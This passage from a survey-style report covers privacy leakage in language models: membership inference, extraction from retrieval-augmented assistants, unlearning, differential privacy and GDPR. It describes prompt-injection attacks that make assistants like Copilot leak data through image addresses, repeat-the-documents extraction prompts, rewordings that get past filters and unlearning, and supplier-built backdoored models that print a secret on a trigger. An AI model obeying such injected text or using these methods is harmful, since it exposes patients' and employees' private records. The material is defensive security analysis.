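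Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *GRPO Privacy Is at Risk*, tested whether attackers could still identify which prompts were used in training. They trained two Qwen models, with 3 and 7 billion weights, on math problems. Attacks that look for memorized text had AUCs below 0.6, even when given the correct answers. The team then built an attack that measures how much more often the trained model solves a problem than the model it started from, and how far its token probabilities have shifted. This attack had AUCs between 0.71 and 0.84.

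The attack worked best on problems that the model had learned to solve during training, and barely worked on those it could already solve every time. It found 7% to 15% of the training prompts at a reported false positive rate of 0.1%. But the test had only 508 problems, so a single false positive would have exceeded that rate, and the true false positive rate could be considerably higher. The models were also trained on the data 60 times, and this repetition probably helped the attacker. *From Representation to Readout* (2026) cites another study in which membership became easier to detect as this kind of training went on.

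Pappu and colleagues found that a model memorized under 0.5% of its reinforcement learning prompts, but Liu and Zhang's team detected training prompts from changes in what a model could do, without needing it to repeat them. Refusal training also changes how a model responds to its training prompts, some of which may come from real users. The detection experiments covered only math problems, so they don't show whether the same method would reveal which requests a developer used to teach a model to refuse.

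## Leakage from retrieved documents

Even if a clinic never trained a model on patient data, its assistant would still have to look up today's appointments through retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), which would put patients' records in the model's context. Patients' protection would then depend mainly on which documents the software fetches and for whom.

### From document to answer

Bodea and colleagues' *SoK*, a review of 72 papers on privacy in RAG, divides the process into indexing, retrieval and generation. Indexing happens before anyone asks a question. Software cuts the clinic's documents into chunks, perhaps a paragraph each. An embedding model then turns each chunk into a vector, a long list of numbers, so that chunks with similar meanings get similar vectors. The software stores the vectors in an index built for fast searching.

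Suppose a nurse types "When is Maria Lopez's next blood test?" The embedding model turns the question into a vector too, and the software picks the chunks with the most similar vectors, perhaps the top five. The search measures only similarity, so the five may include a note about another patient called Lopez. The software then puts the chunks, the question and the clinic's standing instructions into one context, and the model writes its answer.

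The clinic can check permissions at several steps:

| Step | What the software can check | Does the model already have the text? |
|---|---|---|
| Indexing | Whether the document belongs in the index at all | No |
| Search | Whether this user may read each chunk | No |
| Filling the context | Whether this user may read the chunks the search returned | No |
| Writing the answer | Nothing, because the model is working alone | Yes |
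| Showing the answer | Whether the finished text contains protected data (an output filter) | Yes |

Many operators rely on a standing instruction such as "Do not reveal other patients' details". This instruction acts at the fourth step, when the details are already in the context. Like refusal training, it makes some answers less likely, but it leaves the details in the context. The instruction is text in the same context as the user's message, and a different message can make those answers likely again.

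Sometimes an assistant needs information that it mustn't pass on. Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *A Survey of Secure Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, define protected knowledge as content that may support an answer but a policy forbids the system to disclose. A clinic's assistant has to know that Tuesday at ten is taken to offer a patient an appointment, but not who took it, so the software could give it the times without the names. Xu and colleagues conclude that aligning the model can reduce harmful behavior once retrieved text has reached it, but can't by itself prevent the extraction of private documents.

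### Coverage and repetition

*LeakDojo* (Zhang, Dong and colleagues, May 2026) measured how much an attacker can extract from a document store by chatting with the assistant. It tested six existing attacks on 14 language models and four collections: scientific, medical and financial texts, and 577,401 Enron emails. The attacker could send 200 messages and read the answers, but knew only roughly what the system's documents were about.

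Each message in these attacks has two parts. One part steers the search toward documents the attacker hasn't seen yet, and the other tells the model to repeat whatever the search returned. The researchers found that the two parts contribute almost independently, so that

leakage ≈ coverage × repeat rate

Coverage is the number of different documents the search returned, as a share of the most it could have returned in 200 messages. The repeat rate is the share of messages for which the model's reply copied more than half the words of at least one retrieved document, in their original order. Leakage is the number of different documents copied this way, as a share of the same maximum as coverage.

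For one attack on Gemini 3 Flash with the Enron emails, coverage was 87.4% and the repeat rate was 88.5%. Their product is about 77%, somewhat higher than the measured leakage of 72.3%. The product can overestimate leakage because a message counts as a success even if the model copies only one of the documents it received. In a separate test that combined every way of steering the search with every instruction to repeat, the product was close to the measured leakage in most cases.

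The 72.3% is a share of the 1,000 emails that 200 messages could reach at most, since the search returned five emails per message. The attack leaked about 720 emails, or 0.13% of the whole collection. An attacker who sends more messages gets more. In a longer run with a different attack, apparently on the medical collection of 3,633 documents, coverage of the collection rose from 30.4% after 500 messages to 83.7% after 6,000.

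The same attack gave wildly different results on other models, although coverage of the Enron emails was always between 83% and 88%. The difference came from the repeat rate. Here it is beside another attack, which used a longer and more emphatic instruction to repeat:

| Model | Leakage with the brief instruction | Leakage with the emphatic instruction |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 72.3% | 44.4% |
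| GPT-5.1 | 69.5% | 3.3% |
| o4-mini | 20.7% | 28.4% |
| Qwen-3-8B | 10.4% | 64.1% |
| Qwen-3-235B | 0.5% | 65.3% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 0.1% | 64.4% |

Anyone who tested DeepSeek-V3 with only the brief instruction would have concluded that it almost never leaks. The two attacks also steer the search differently, but that can't explain a gap this large, because the emphatic attack had lower coverage.

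Models that scored higher on a standard test of following instructions tended to repeat retrieved documents more often (correlation 0.578, p = 0.039). This makes sense because "repeat the text above" is an instruction, and often a legitimate one. A nurse may want the exact wording of a referral letter, for example. But instruction-following scores account for only about a third of the variation between models. DeepSeek-V3 had one of the lowest scores and still leaked 64.4% in the second attack. Zhang and colleagues also found that systems whose answers stuck more closely to the retrieved documents leaked more, which is a problem for a clinic that wants accurate answers.

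On the financial texts, a filter on incoming messages cut leakage from most attacks on DeepSeek-V3 to below 1%, because the attacks contained recognizable words like "repeat". When the researchers disguised the request as a harmless task, leakage still reached up to 59.6% with this filter, and up to 30.0% with an added output filter. Having another model summarize the documents first also reduced leakage. But the researchers counted only copied wording, so an answer that gave a patient's diagnosis in new words might not count as a leak.

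Refusals, like message filters, lower the repeat rate, but an attacker can raise it again by rewording the request. Access control lowers coverage instead. If the search returns only documents the attacker is allowed to read, coverage of all other documents is zero, so they can't leak whatever the repeat rate.

### Instructions hidden in documents

In an indirect prompt injection, an attacker who may have no access to the assistant writes instructions into a web page, document or email and waits for the assistant to retrieve it. The model can't reliably distinguish these instructions from its user's.

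The best-documented case in an office product is EchoLeak, a flaw that the security company Aim Labs reported to Microsoft in January 2025. It affected Microsoft 365 Copilot, an assistant that answers questions using an employee's emails, chats and files. In *EchoLeak*, Reddy and Gujral (2025) reconstructed the attack from public reports. An outsider sent an employee an email that read like ordinary business correspondence but contained instructions for Copilot. When the employee later asked Copilot a work question, it retrieved this email along with internal documents. Copilot followed the instructions and put confidential details into a web address in its answer. The employee's software then tried to load an image from that address, which sent the details to the attacker without the employee clicking on anything.

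The attack got past Microsoft's classifier for injected instructions, its filter for removing outside links from answers, and its list of approved sites for images. Copilot's permissions did not stop it either, because Copilot was searching on behalf of an employee who was allowed to read the internal documents. TechRepublic's *First Known Zero-Click AI Exploit* (2025) quotes Aim's researchers, who objected that an "underprivileged email" shouldn't be able to relate to privileged data at all. Refusal training offered little protection, because the employee's question was legitimate and the email appeared to be addressed to a person.

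Microsoft finished fixing the flaw on its own servers in May 2025, so customers had nothing to install. Aim published its findings on June 11, and Microsoft said it had no evidence that anyone had used the flaw against customers. According to Reddy and Gujral, Copilot now also strips certain links and images from outside content.

The fix closed one route, but Willison (2025), a software developer who writes about AI security, points out that the same kind of attack is possible whenever a system combines access to private data, exposure to malicious text and a way to send data out. In ChatGPT's Deep Research tool, a similar flaw called ShadowLeak let an email make the tool send out data from a connected Gmail account. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) notes that the tool sent the data from the provider's servers, so an employer monitoring its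 own computers might not have noticed the leak.

*ReLeak* (Simonovich, December 2026) described three further attacks of this kind on Copilot, which needed only an email and an ordinary request from the user. *Cato AI Labs details three ReLeak zero-click attacks on Microsoft 365 Copilot* (AIAIAI.FYI, 2026) reports that the data could leave through an image address, a link to a saved file, or code, and that a documented block on outgoing traffic had failed. Microsoft fixed all three flaws between September 17 and November 15, and the researchers knew of no real attacks using them. In *An Unread Email Could Turn Microsoft 365 Copilot Into a Data Thief*, Faisal (2026) quotes their verdict that "too little progress has been made".

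### Finding out whether a document is in the store

An attacker may only want to know whether a certain document is in the store. At the addiction clinic from the earlier example, finding that a man's referral letter is in the store shows that he is a patient. This is membership inference again, but it is simpler against a document store than against weights. The attacker doesn't need token probabilities or reference models, because the retrieved text changes the answer directly.

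Xu and colleagues list several methods for testing whether a document is in an assistant's store. In one, the attacker already has the document and asks questions that the assistant can answer correctly only if it has the document too. Another compares the assistant's answer with the document's text. Near-copies on the web help to hide a text in a large training set, but they do little to hide a referral letter in the store, because the letter may contain details that no other document there does. The questions can also look harmless, so a model trained to refuse requests for patients' records might answer one about a rare drug interaction, even though the answer shows that a particular man's letter is in the store.

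### Long conversations and memory

A record that the software fetches for the first question usually stays in the context for later ones, so an attacker who gets a refusal can try to extract the same text with a different question. A test that sends only one message per conversation won't detect this kind of leak.

In *Beyond Single-Turn Privacy*, Khaderi, Makhlouf and Zhioua (2026) measured how conversation history affects leakage of memorized training data rather than retrieved documents. They held ten-turn conversations with three older open models trained on the Enron emails, and connected the models to a store of Wikipedia articles that contained none of the contact details they were looking for. They counted an email address or phone number as a leak only if it wasn't already in the model's input, which excluded 29% to 53% of the apparent leaks.

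With retrieval on, the models disclosed 3.6 to 4.9 times as many details when the software kept the whole conversation as when it cleared the history after each turn. Keeping only the previous turn led to about as much disclosure as keeping everything. Retrieval itself reduced disclosure, by 74% to 83% with the history cleared but by only 26% to 38% with it kept. Random passages of the same length had much of the same effect, so the models were probably responding largely to the extra text, whatever it said, and the effect is not a reliable way to protect patients.

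An assistant's memory can carry both private facts and injected instructions from one conversation to the next. TechRadar's *Experts manage to hack Microsoft Copilot by continually asking it questions about itself* (August 2026) reported on CoSnitch, a chain of flaws in Copilot that the security company Varonis found and Microsoft has since fixed. The attack used malicious links and text planted in Copilot's persistent memory. Such text can keep affecting answers after the user has closed the conversation and deleted the message it came from.

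Each note that an assistant saves to memory also needs an assigned owner. If the clinic's assistant kept a single set of notes for all its users, a note from one patient's chat could appear in another patient's context. The software should therefore apply the same permission checks to notes as to any other document.

### Checking permission before the search

Access control in a RAG system requires every chunk to carry a list of who may read it. The software takes the user's identity from the login, never from what the user types, and searches only the chunks that this user may read. If a patient writes "I am Dr. Berg, show me all of today's patients", the software still searches only that patient's own records.

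When this works, it provides a guarantee of the sort that a refusal can't. Let D be the document store, r a record that the user may not read, m any message and a any answer. Then

Pr(a | m, D) = Pr(a | m, D without r)

The equation means that the assistant is exactly as likely to give any particular answer as it would be if the record did not exist. This holds for every message the user might send and for any model, including one with no refusal training. The user therefore can't get the assistant to copy the record, or use its answers to test whether the record is in the collection. An injected instruction doesn't change this, because the search still runs with the user's permissions.

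The guarantee assumes that the forbidden record affects nothing else the model receives. The software should therefore check permissions before the search ranks the results. If it instead picks the five best matches from the whole store and then deletes those the user may not read, the model may receive only three documents and give a less detailed answer. The user never sees text from the deleted documents, but the missing detail hints that something relevant exists. The equation also covers only this store. If the clinic fine-tuned the model on the same record, the phone number may be in the weights, where no permission list applies.

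### Where access control fails

Software enforces permissions as somebody wrote them, including the mistakes. If an administrator once shared a folder of referral letters with the whole staff, the receptionist's AI assistant may search it. The receptionist no longer needs to know that the folder exists, because a loosely related question can bring up a letter. Permissions also go out of date. If the index copies them once a night, a nurse who changed departments this morning can search the old department's records until tonight.

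Shared indexes add a further risk. A supplier might keep the documents of 50 clinics in one index and separate them by a label on each chunk, so one missing label can expose a patient's records to the other 49 clinics. Some search software also ranks results by how rare a word is across the entire index, so documents that a user can't read may still affect the order of the results they see. Separate indexes avoid both problems but cost more.

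A more serious mistake is to give the assistant broader rights than its user. The clinic's assistant serves every patient, so the simplest design is to give it one database account that can read every record. The database then approves every request because the account has permission. Only the model's refusal keeps a patient from getting someone else's phone number, so the clinic is again relying on a model that refuses 999 times out of 1,000. To avoid this, the software has to pass the user's identity to the database, so that it checks the user's rights instead of the assistant's.

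Summaries can lose the permissions of the documents they came from. Suppose a doctor asks the assistant to summarize the week's case notes and saves the result in a folder that all staff can read. The new file takes on the folder's permissions, and the receptionist's next search may return a sentence about a patient's relapse. A strict rule would let people read the summary only if they can read every source. If the notes came from several doctors, almost nobody might qualify, which would give staff a reason to loosen the rule.

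Access control limits what a user may read, but not where the information goes next. An assistant can fetch a file its user is allowed to see and then put too much of it into an email, as the agents did in Guo and colleagues' tests. EchoLeak also used only documents the employee could open. Reddy and Gujral suggest also limiting which documents the assistant may combine. By default, it would answer only from internal sources, use outside emails only when the user asks, and get the user's consent before contacting an outside address. They ran no experiments, so their ratings of these defenses are theoretical.

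A booking assistant can't keep outside emails and internal records fully apart, because it has to read patients' emails and compare them with the appointment book. The clinic can still restrict what the assistant sends out, for example by letting it reply only to the address on the patient's file and by stopping the chat window from loading anything from outside the clinic's own systems.

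## Protections that limit what is stored or shown

Access control can keep a patient's record out of the model's context, but it can't remove her phone number from weights that already encode it. Protections applied before or during training limit what the model learns. Unlearning and output filters are applied after training and are more like refusal, because they may leave the data in the weights.

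### Before training: removing records, details and duplicates

The simplest protection is to leave the patient's records out of the training data. A model that never trained on her number can produce it only by guessing or by finding it in the context, no matter how many times someone asks. This holds even if an attacker has the weights.

Leaving a person's data out of training protects it only if no copy remains. The clinic can search its own files, but the number may also be in a forwarded email that a contractor kept, or on a web page in someone else's training set. Leaving one person out can also change the risk for others, as Borkar and colleagues found when they deleted email addresses and retrained the model.

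If the clinic needs its notes for training, it can remove the personal details and keep the rest. Joshi and Smith (2025), in *Randomized Masked Finetuning*, cite work in which anonymizing text reduced privacy leakage by 97% to 99% and performance by about 10%. The details this misses are often written in unusual ways, such as a phone number spelled out in words. A note can also identify a patient without a name or number, for instance by mentioning that she is the mayor and has just had twins.

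Removing duplicates helps because repetition makes memorization more likely. Standard deduplication looks for long repeated passages, so it misses an email address that recurs in otherwise different messages. In Joshi and Smith's sample of 10,000 Enron emails, one address appeared 879 times. They fine-tuned a model on three versions of these emails. The first was unchanged, and the second left out headers with repeated addresses. The third kept the first occurrence of each address and replaced later ones with invented addresses, so kay.mann@enron.com might become bob.mann@yahoo.org.

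The researchers then sent each model 16,000 snippets of web text and counted the real addresses in its output. The model trained on the unchanged emails output about 0.3% of the 24,480 addresses, on average over the training run. Removing headers cut this by 69%, and replacing addresses cut it by 81%. Replacement raised the model's perplexity, a measure of how badly it predicts text, by only 6%, compared with 24% for removal.

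Neither method eliminated the leaks, and models sometimes memorize text that appeared only once. Some of the remaining leaks may be guesses, since the count included only addresses in the form firstname.lastname, which are the easiest to guess.

### During training: differential privacy

Removing duplicates makes leaks rarer without setting a limit on them. Differential privacy sets one. Imagine training a model twice, once on a dataset D and once on D′, which is the same except that one record is missing. Training involves random choices, so each run could produce many different models. A training procedure M is (ε, δ)-differentially private if, for every such pair of datasets and every set S of possible models,

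Pr[M(D) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε · Pr[M(D′) ∈ S] + δ

and the same holds with D and D′ swapped. The number ε (epsilon) limits how much one record can change the probabilities. At ε = 0 it can't change them at all, apart from δ, and at ε = 2 it can multiply them by at most e², or about 7.4. The number δ (delta) is a small allowance for outcomes that exceed this ratio.

The usual way to achieve this is DP-SGD, a modified version of the standard training algorithm, stochastic gradient descent. For each record in a batch, the standard algorithm computes a gradient, which gives the change in the weights that would most quickly reduce the loss on that record. It then averages the gradients and adjusts the weights accordingly. DP-SGD adds two steps:

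update = (1/B) · (Σ clip(g_i, C) + noise)

Here B is the batch size and g_i is the gradient for record i. Clipping shrinks any gradient longer than a fixed length C down to that length. Otherwise, a note full of rare drug names might change the weights ten times as much as a standard appointment reminder. The algorithm then adds random noise in proportion to C, because even a clipped gradient would otherwise leave an exact trace. No fixed amount of noise could hide a record with an enormous gradient, which is why clipping comes first. Each update adds some privacy loss, and the developer adds up the losses from all updates to get the final ε.

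The definition leads directly to a limit on membership inference. Let S be all the models for which an attacker's test says "this record was in the training data". The probability on the left is then the test's true positive rate (TPR), and the one on the right is its false positive rate (FPR):

TPR ≤ e^ε · FPR + δ

Under differential privacy with ε = 2 and a negligible δ, a membership inference attack with a 1% false positive rate has a true positive rate of at most about 7.4%. This limit applies to LiRA and any future attack, even if the attacker has the weights. If one person in a hundred in a town has been to the clinic, a positive result from such an attack would be right at most 7% of the time.

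There is a similar limit on extraction. Che, Xu and Yuan (2026), in *Memorization Is Not Extraction*, consider an attacker who may send any number of prompts but must settle on a short list of candidates for the secret. The chance that the secret is on the list is at most

e^ε · κ + δ

where κ is the best chance the attacker would have had without the model, given everything else they know. Suppose the attacker knows all but the last four digits of a phone number. With one candidate, κ is 1 in 10,000, and at ε = 2 the limit is about 1 in 1,350. With 1,000 candidates, κ is 10% and the limit is 74%. Differential privacy therefore does little for secrets that are easy to guess, such as whether a patient has diabetes.

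These limits still hold after any later change to the model that doesn't use the record again, a guarantee that refusal training lacks. In Zhang and Mireshghallah's experiment, training on trivia made DeepSeek-V3.1 reveal more memorized email addresses. Such training could not make a differentially private model exceed its limit.

### What happens when a record is repeated

The guarantee covers one record at a time. If a phone number is in five records, deleting it from the dataset means removing all five, and each removal can multiply the probabilities by e^ε. Five copies at ε = 2 therefore give ε = 10. Since e^10 is about 22,000, the formula then limits the true positive rate to 22,000% at a false positive rate of 1%, which is no restriction because the rate cannot exceed 100%.

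Che and colleagues use a more exact rule for repeated records, which never goes above 100%. These are the limits at a false positive rate of 1%, ignoring δ:

| Copies of the record | Total ε | Limit on TPR, simple formula | Limit on TPR, exact rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 7.4% | 7.4% |
| 2 | 4 | 54.6% | 54.6% |
| 3 | 6 | none | 93.9% |
| 5 | 10 | none | 99.9% |

The exact rule doesn't protect the patient, because a test that finds 99.9% of members is close to perfect. A developer can partly avoid this by treating everything about one patient as a single record and clipping its combined effect, though this usually reduces performance more. Even then, the patient's phone number may be in her husband's file as his emergency contact.

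### VaultGemma and its retest

In September 2025 Google released VaultGemma, a language model with 1 billion weights, trained with differential privacy from the start. Sinha, Mesnard and colleagues (2025) give its guarantee in *VaultGemma* as ε ≤ 2.0 and δ ≤ 1.1 × 10⁻¹⁰. Training took 100,000 updates, each using about 518,000 pieces of text. In any one direction, the noise added to each update was typically about 0.6 times the most that a single piece could contribute. That is enough to obscure one piece but small compared with what half a million pieces have in common.

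The guarantee protects a sequence of 1,024 tokens, or roughly 770 words, rather than a person or even a document. The software packed short documents together and split long ones, so a long medical history could be spread over several sequences. Google also included some documents in the training mixture up to seven times. The guarantee counts repeated sequences separately, so seven copies would raise ε to 14.

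Privacy came at a considerable cost in performance. The figures are percentages of correct answers:

| Test | VaultGemma 1B | Gemma 3 1B | GPT-2 (1.5 billion weights) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trivia (TriviaQA) | 11.2 | 39.8 | 6.0 |
| Easier science questions (ARC-E) | 51.8 | 71.3 | 51.1 |
| Choosing how a passage continues (HellaSwag) | 39.1 | 61.0 | 47.9 |

Sinha and colleagues report that VaultGemma performs about as well as ordinary models from roughly five years earlier. Part of its gap to Gemma 3 comes from using the data and training recipe of the older Gemma 2, rather than from differential privacy. But a large loss on trivia is expected with DP-SGD, because it limits what a model can learn from any single record, whether that record contains a patient's number or an obscure fact that few documents mention.

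The loss also shows up in longer answers. *The Privacy-Hallucination Tradeoff in Differentially Private Language Models* (2026) scored the factual accuracy of text the models wrote. On science topics, VaultGemma averaged 39.5%, Gemma 3 1B 50.4% and GPT-2 39.1%. On AI topics, VaultGemma averaged 43.2%, Gemma 3 1B 51.9% and GPT-2 27.7%.

Google also ran the verbatim continuation test on about a million training samples. It found no exact copies or near-copies, which it defined as differing by at most 10%. Every earlier Gemma model in the comparison had memorized a detectable amount.

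*Extractable Memorization from Differentially Private Large Language Model* (Diwan, Wang and Alabi, 2026) repeated the test on text that models are much more likely to memorize. It used about 14,500 passages that appear at least five times in the Pile and whose first half is always followed by the same text there. VaultGemma completed 7.6% of them exactly, compared with 10.9% for Gemma 2 2B, an ordinary model with a similar training recipe. With five tries per passage, the figures rose to 9.8% and 13.6%.

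This result is consistent with both the guarantee and Google's test. Most of Google's million samples probably appeared only once, the case the guarantee covers best. A passage that appears five times has a total ε of 10, at which the guarantee permits almost any amount of memorization. Diwan and colleagues acknowledge that Google never promised that VaultGemma would resist this kind of attack.

They also had no access to VaultGemma's training data, so they could not verify whether, or how often, the passages appeared in it. The Pile is a different collection, though popular web text tends to be in both. The comparison with Gemma 2 2B also doesn't show exactly how much differential privacy helped, because that model is about twice VaultGemma's size and larger models memorize more. Llama 3.2 1B, which is closer in size but was built differently, completed 10.7%.

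Diwan and colleagues then sent VaultGemma 200 prompts such as "You can call David at". In two cases, they matched details in the output to real people, including a British council employee. They say this does not prove memorization. Still, a guarantee for single sequences may not protect a patient whose details appear on many web pages.

The guarantee also covers only VaultGemma's pre-training. If the clinic fine-tuned the model on its notes in the ordinary way, the notes would have no protection. Privately fine-tuning an ordinary base model protects the notes but leaves the pre-training data exposed. Sinha and colleagues warn that calling such a model "private" can create a false sense of security.

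### After training: unlearning

A patient may ask a clinic to delete her data after a model trained on it is already in use. Retraining without her records would work, but for a large model it takes weeks or months. Unlearning methods try to get the same result by adjusting the existing weights.

The crudest method, gradient ascent, reverses training to raise the loss on the unwanted text, but this can ruin the model's other abilities. Negative preference optimization (NPO) is more stable. It lowers the probability of the unwanted answers relative to the model's starting state, much like DPO with only the worse answer of each pair. Representation misdirection for unlearning (RMU) instead changes the activations that the unwanted text produces. Because NPO is so similar to refusal training, it is also unclear whether NPO removes the information or just makes it less likely to come out.

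In *Can LLMs Truly Forget?* (2026), Gupta, Surisetty and colleagues at the University of Massachusetts Amherst and Microsoft taught a model with 3 billion weights facts about 200 invented authors, then used four unlearning methods to make it forget two of those authors. The standard test compares the model with one that never learned about those two. Three methods scored between 0.92 and 1.00 out of 1, and the fourth, RMU, scored 0.77. Microsoft Research publicized the results on November 30 in *AI models told to forget can still be made to remember* (2026).

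A second model then wrote prompts to recover the facts and revised any that failed. Some prompts gave the unlearned model a role to play, and others claimed to come from someone in authority or asked it to complete an encyclopedia entry. The attacks succeeded in 72.8% of tests after NPO and 84.3% after RMU, with the other two methods in between. Before unlearning, they succeeded in 87.5%. One model with a nearly perfect score of 0.999 gave an author's birthplace correctly when the prompt called the question important and mentioned academic research.

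These rates probably overstate how much the models remembered. An automated judge scored each answer from 0 to 1 and counted anything above 0.2 as a leak. A person who checked ten answers agreed with the judge on seven. In one of the disagreements, the judge counted a leak even though the model had called an author's parents an architect and a journalist when they were a florist and a game developer. Gupta and colleagues also don't report how often the judge would find leaks in a model that had never learned about the two authors. But some of the recovered answers matched the originals word for word, which is hard to explain by chance.

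The wording of the question made a large difference. Multiple-choice prompts succeeded 45% to 70% of the time, while RMU's rate on encyclopedia entries was 95%. Plain translations into seven languages revealed facts in 3% of cases, though this test looked for shared wording and may have missed some answers. The study covers one small model and invented people, so the rates may not apply to patient records.

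Indirect questions can also get around unlearning. *Leak-Resistant Unlearning* (2026) found that facts were often easier to recover with questions that require several steps of reasoning than with direct ones. After unlearning, the clinic's assistant might fail to answer "What is Maria Lopez's number?" but still give the number of the patient who had Tuesday's first appointment.

Exact wording seems easier to unlearn than the facts it conveys. *Forget What Comes Next* (2026) tested methods for making a model forget news articles. One method cut word-for-word copying to the level of a model retrained without the articles, while keeping 91% of the original model's general performance. No method cut the model's ability to answer questions about the articles to the retrained model's level while keeping more than two thirds of that performance.

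### Has the model forgotten or only stopped answering?

Several researchers have tested whether unlearned information remains in a model without relying on the model's answers. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) examined models that had unlearned hazardous cybersecurity knowledge and concluded that most of the unlearning methods appeared to hide the knowledge instead of removing it. According to a Chinese news report on the work, 凤凰网's *Anthropic拆穿AI假遗忘！46万神经元动几十个，黑客知识就复活* (2026), some of the models scored little better than chance on a multiple-choice test, but 14 of the 23 still gave the correct full answer the highest probability for most of the questions they had got right before unlearning.

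In a few models, resetting several dozen of about 460,000 neurons was enough to bring some correct answers back to first place. For two of the methods, removing a single direction from the activations raised the share of correct answers in first place from 32–47% to 72–84%. Arditi and colleagues found a similar result for refusal.

凤凰网 also describes a 2024 experiment by Deeb and Roger, who retrained unlearned models on some of the facts the models were supposed to have forgotten. The models recovered 88% of their original accuracy on other forgotten facts, even though those facts couldn't be inferred from the ones used in retraining. If the same applies to personal data, a clinic that made a model unlearn a hundred phone numbers and later trained it on ten of them could bring back some of the other ninety.

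There is also evidence that unlearning can reduce what a model knows, not only what it answers. *A Lie Detector Test for Language Models* (2026) used a method that estimates what a model knows even when its answers conceal it. Models trained to hide their knowledge still scored 0.85, far above the 0.30 for questions they really couldn't answer. After unlearning with RMU, the score of a model with 9 billion weights fell from 0.85 to 0.39, about the same as for unknown questions. NPO produced a similar drop in one model but only a partial one in another.

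A low score on one test is still weak evidence of removal. RMU looked like real erasure here, but it had the highest recovery rate in Gupta and colleagues' attacks, although those attacks involved different models and facts. According to the survey *LLM Unlearning for Cyber Defense* (2026), no standard test reliably shows whether a model has lost information or only behaves as if it has.

A dishonest supplier could exploit this. Che and colleagues describe models that pass the usual loss-based checks but print a secret word for word in response to one special prompt. Building such a model requires control of the training run, so a model is unlikely to behave this way by accident. But a clinic that receives only a supplier's test results couldn't rule out this behavior.

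Unlearning can draw attention to what it was supposed to hide. *Compared to What?* (2026) compared unlearned models with matching models that had never learned the same facts. The unlearned models gave the correct answers probabilities that were about 3,000 times lower in one case and billions of times lower in others. Part of the drop was general damage to the model, but the comparison flagged every unlearned model in the study. If a clinic tried to remove a patient's record from a model, someone with a suitable comparison model might therefore find out that the record had been in the training data.

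Another approach is to keep facts out of the weights from the start. *Co-LMLM* (2026) trained a model to look facts up in an external store, so a fact can be removed by deleting its entry. In a test on the same invented authors that Gupta and colleagues used, deleting entries made the model statistically indistinguishable from one that had never learned those facts, with no loss of general ability. The clinic would then need to control access to the store, as it would for any other collection of documents.

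### Output filters

An output filter acts last, after the model has produced some or all of its answer. The simplest kind compares the text with a list of forbidden strings. Unlike refusal training, it can guarantee that a listed string never appears verbatim, because no prompt can change how the comparison works.

Ippolito, Tramèr and colleagues (2022), in *Preventing Verbatim Memorization in Language Models Gives a False Sense of Privacy*, built a filter of this kind to test how much protection such a guarantee gives. Before the model adds a token, the filter checks whether that token would complete a ten-token run on a list taken from the training data. If so, the software must pick another token. For the Pile, the researchers listed every ten-token run that appeared at least ten times, and stored the list in 1.6 gigabytes. Their storage method occasionally blocks harmless text but never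 misses a listed run.

The filter stopped all exact copies of the listed text, but near-copies still got through. When the filter blocked the most likely token, the next most likely was often a small variation, such as "&" instead of "and", a misspelling or an extra space. The model then continued with the memorized passage until the filter blocked another token.

The researchers found the same weakness in GitHub's Copilot, a programming assistant with an optional filter to block suggestions that matched public code for about 150 characters. The filter stopped Copilot from completing a famous function from the video game *Quake*, but let the function through with French variable names when the prompt used them. A French programmer might have done this without meaning to evade the filter.

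That study is from 2022, but later filters have the same basic problem, as EchoLeak and the disguised requests in Zhang and colleagues' tests showed. Providers can add filters that look for meaning or for patterns such as phone numbers. These catch more than exact matching does, but they still miss some private data and block some harmless text.

A phone number is far too short to trigger a 150-character rule. The clinic could instead block every number in its patient files, but an attacker might ask for the digits as words, in reverse order or one per message. If the filter stops only real patients' numbers, an attacker can also confirm a guessed number by asking the assistant to repeat it and seeing whether the answer is blocked.

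Unlike refusal and unlearning, a filter stays the same when the model is trained further. But it protects only the product it is part of, because anyone who has the weights can run the model without the filter.

### Which protections cover which routes

In this table, "lowers the risk" means that a protection makes a leak less likely but sets no fixed limit on the risk. The column on retrieved documents also covers attempts to find out whether a document is in the store.

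| Protection | Extraction from the weights | Membership inference on the weights | Leaks of retrieved documents | Inference of unrecorded facts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leaving the record out of training | Prevents recall if no copy remains | Prevents it if no copy remains | No effect | No effect |
| Removing personal details before training | Prevents recall of details removed everywhere | Lowers the risk | No effect unless the store is cleaned too | Little effect |
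| Removing duplicates | Lowers the risk | Lowers the risk | No effect | No effect |
| Differential privacy | Sets a limit, weaker for repeated or guessable data | Sets a limit, weaker for repeated data | No effect | No effect |
| Unlearning | Lowers the risk, sometimes reversibly | Uncertain, and may leave a trace | No effect | Little effect |
| Output filter | Blocks listed wording, but not all variations | No effect if the attacker can read probabilities | Blocks listed wording, but not all variations | Can block some answers |
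| Access control on documents | No effect | No effect | Prevents leaks to users without permission, if the rules are right | No effect |
| Refusal training | Lowers the risk for requests like those in training | No reliable effect | Lowers the risk | Lowers the risk |

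## How courts and regulators treat a model that declines to disclose

Suppose a patient learns that a supplier trained a model on her records and asks the supplier to erase her phone number. The supplier replies that the model now declines to disclose it. Refusal training mainly changes what a model usually outputs, so whether this reply satisfies the law depends on whether the rule in question concerns usual outputs, what the model contains, or what someone could make it output.

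### When a trained model counts as anonymous

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) covers any information relating to an identified or identifiable person, but not anonymous information. In September 2024 the Irish regulator asked the European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together the EU's national regulators, whether a model trained on personal data can count as anonymous.

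In *Opinion 28/2024 on certain data protection aspects* (2024), the EDPB concluded that whether a model is anonymous depends on the model. Personal data may remain "absorbed" in the weights even if nobody designed the model to output it. A model is anonymous only if it is very unlikely that anyone could extract a person's data directly from the model or obtain it, intentionally or not, through queries.

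Both probabilities must be insignificant "for any data subject", so a model that protects 999 patients but readily discloses the thousandth patient's number is not anonymous.

Regulators have to consider "all the means reasonably likely to be used" by the developer or anyone else. They must weigh the cost and time involved, the available technology, and who might get access to the model, even unintentionally. A model that anyone can download may need tougher testing than one that only employees can use. The European Data Protection Board also tells regulators to consider direct access to the model. The developer always has this access, and refusal training does little to protect against it.

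The board takes into account measures that act on outputs, but notes that they may lower the risk from queries without lowering the risk of direct extraction. It also treats a model's resistance to well-known attacks as evidence about those attacks only.

The board sets no numerical threshold for "insignificant". The one in 12,000 chance from the worked example of refusal training might be acceptable to a regulator who considered only a single request, but a script can repeat the request until it succeeds. Running a script is a means that people are reasonably likely to use unless something limits the number of messages.

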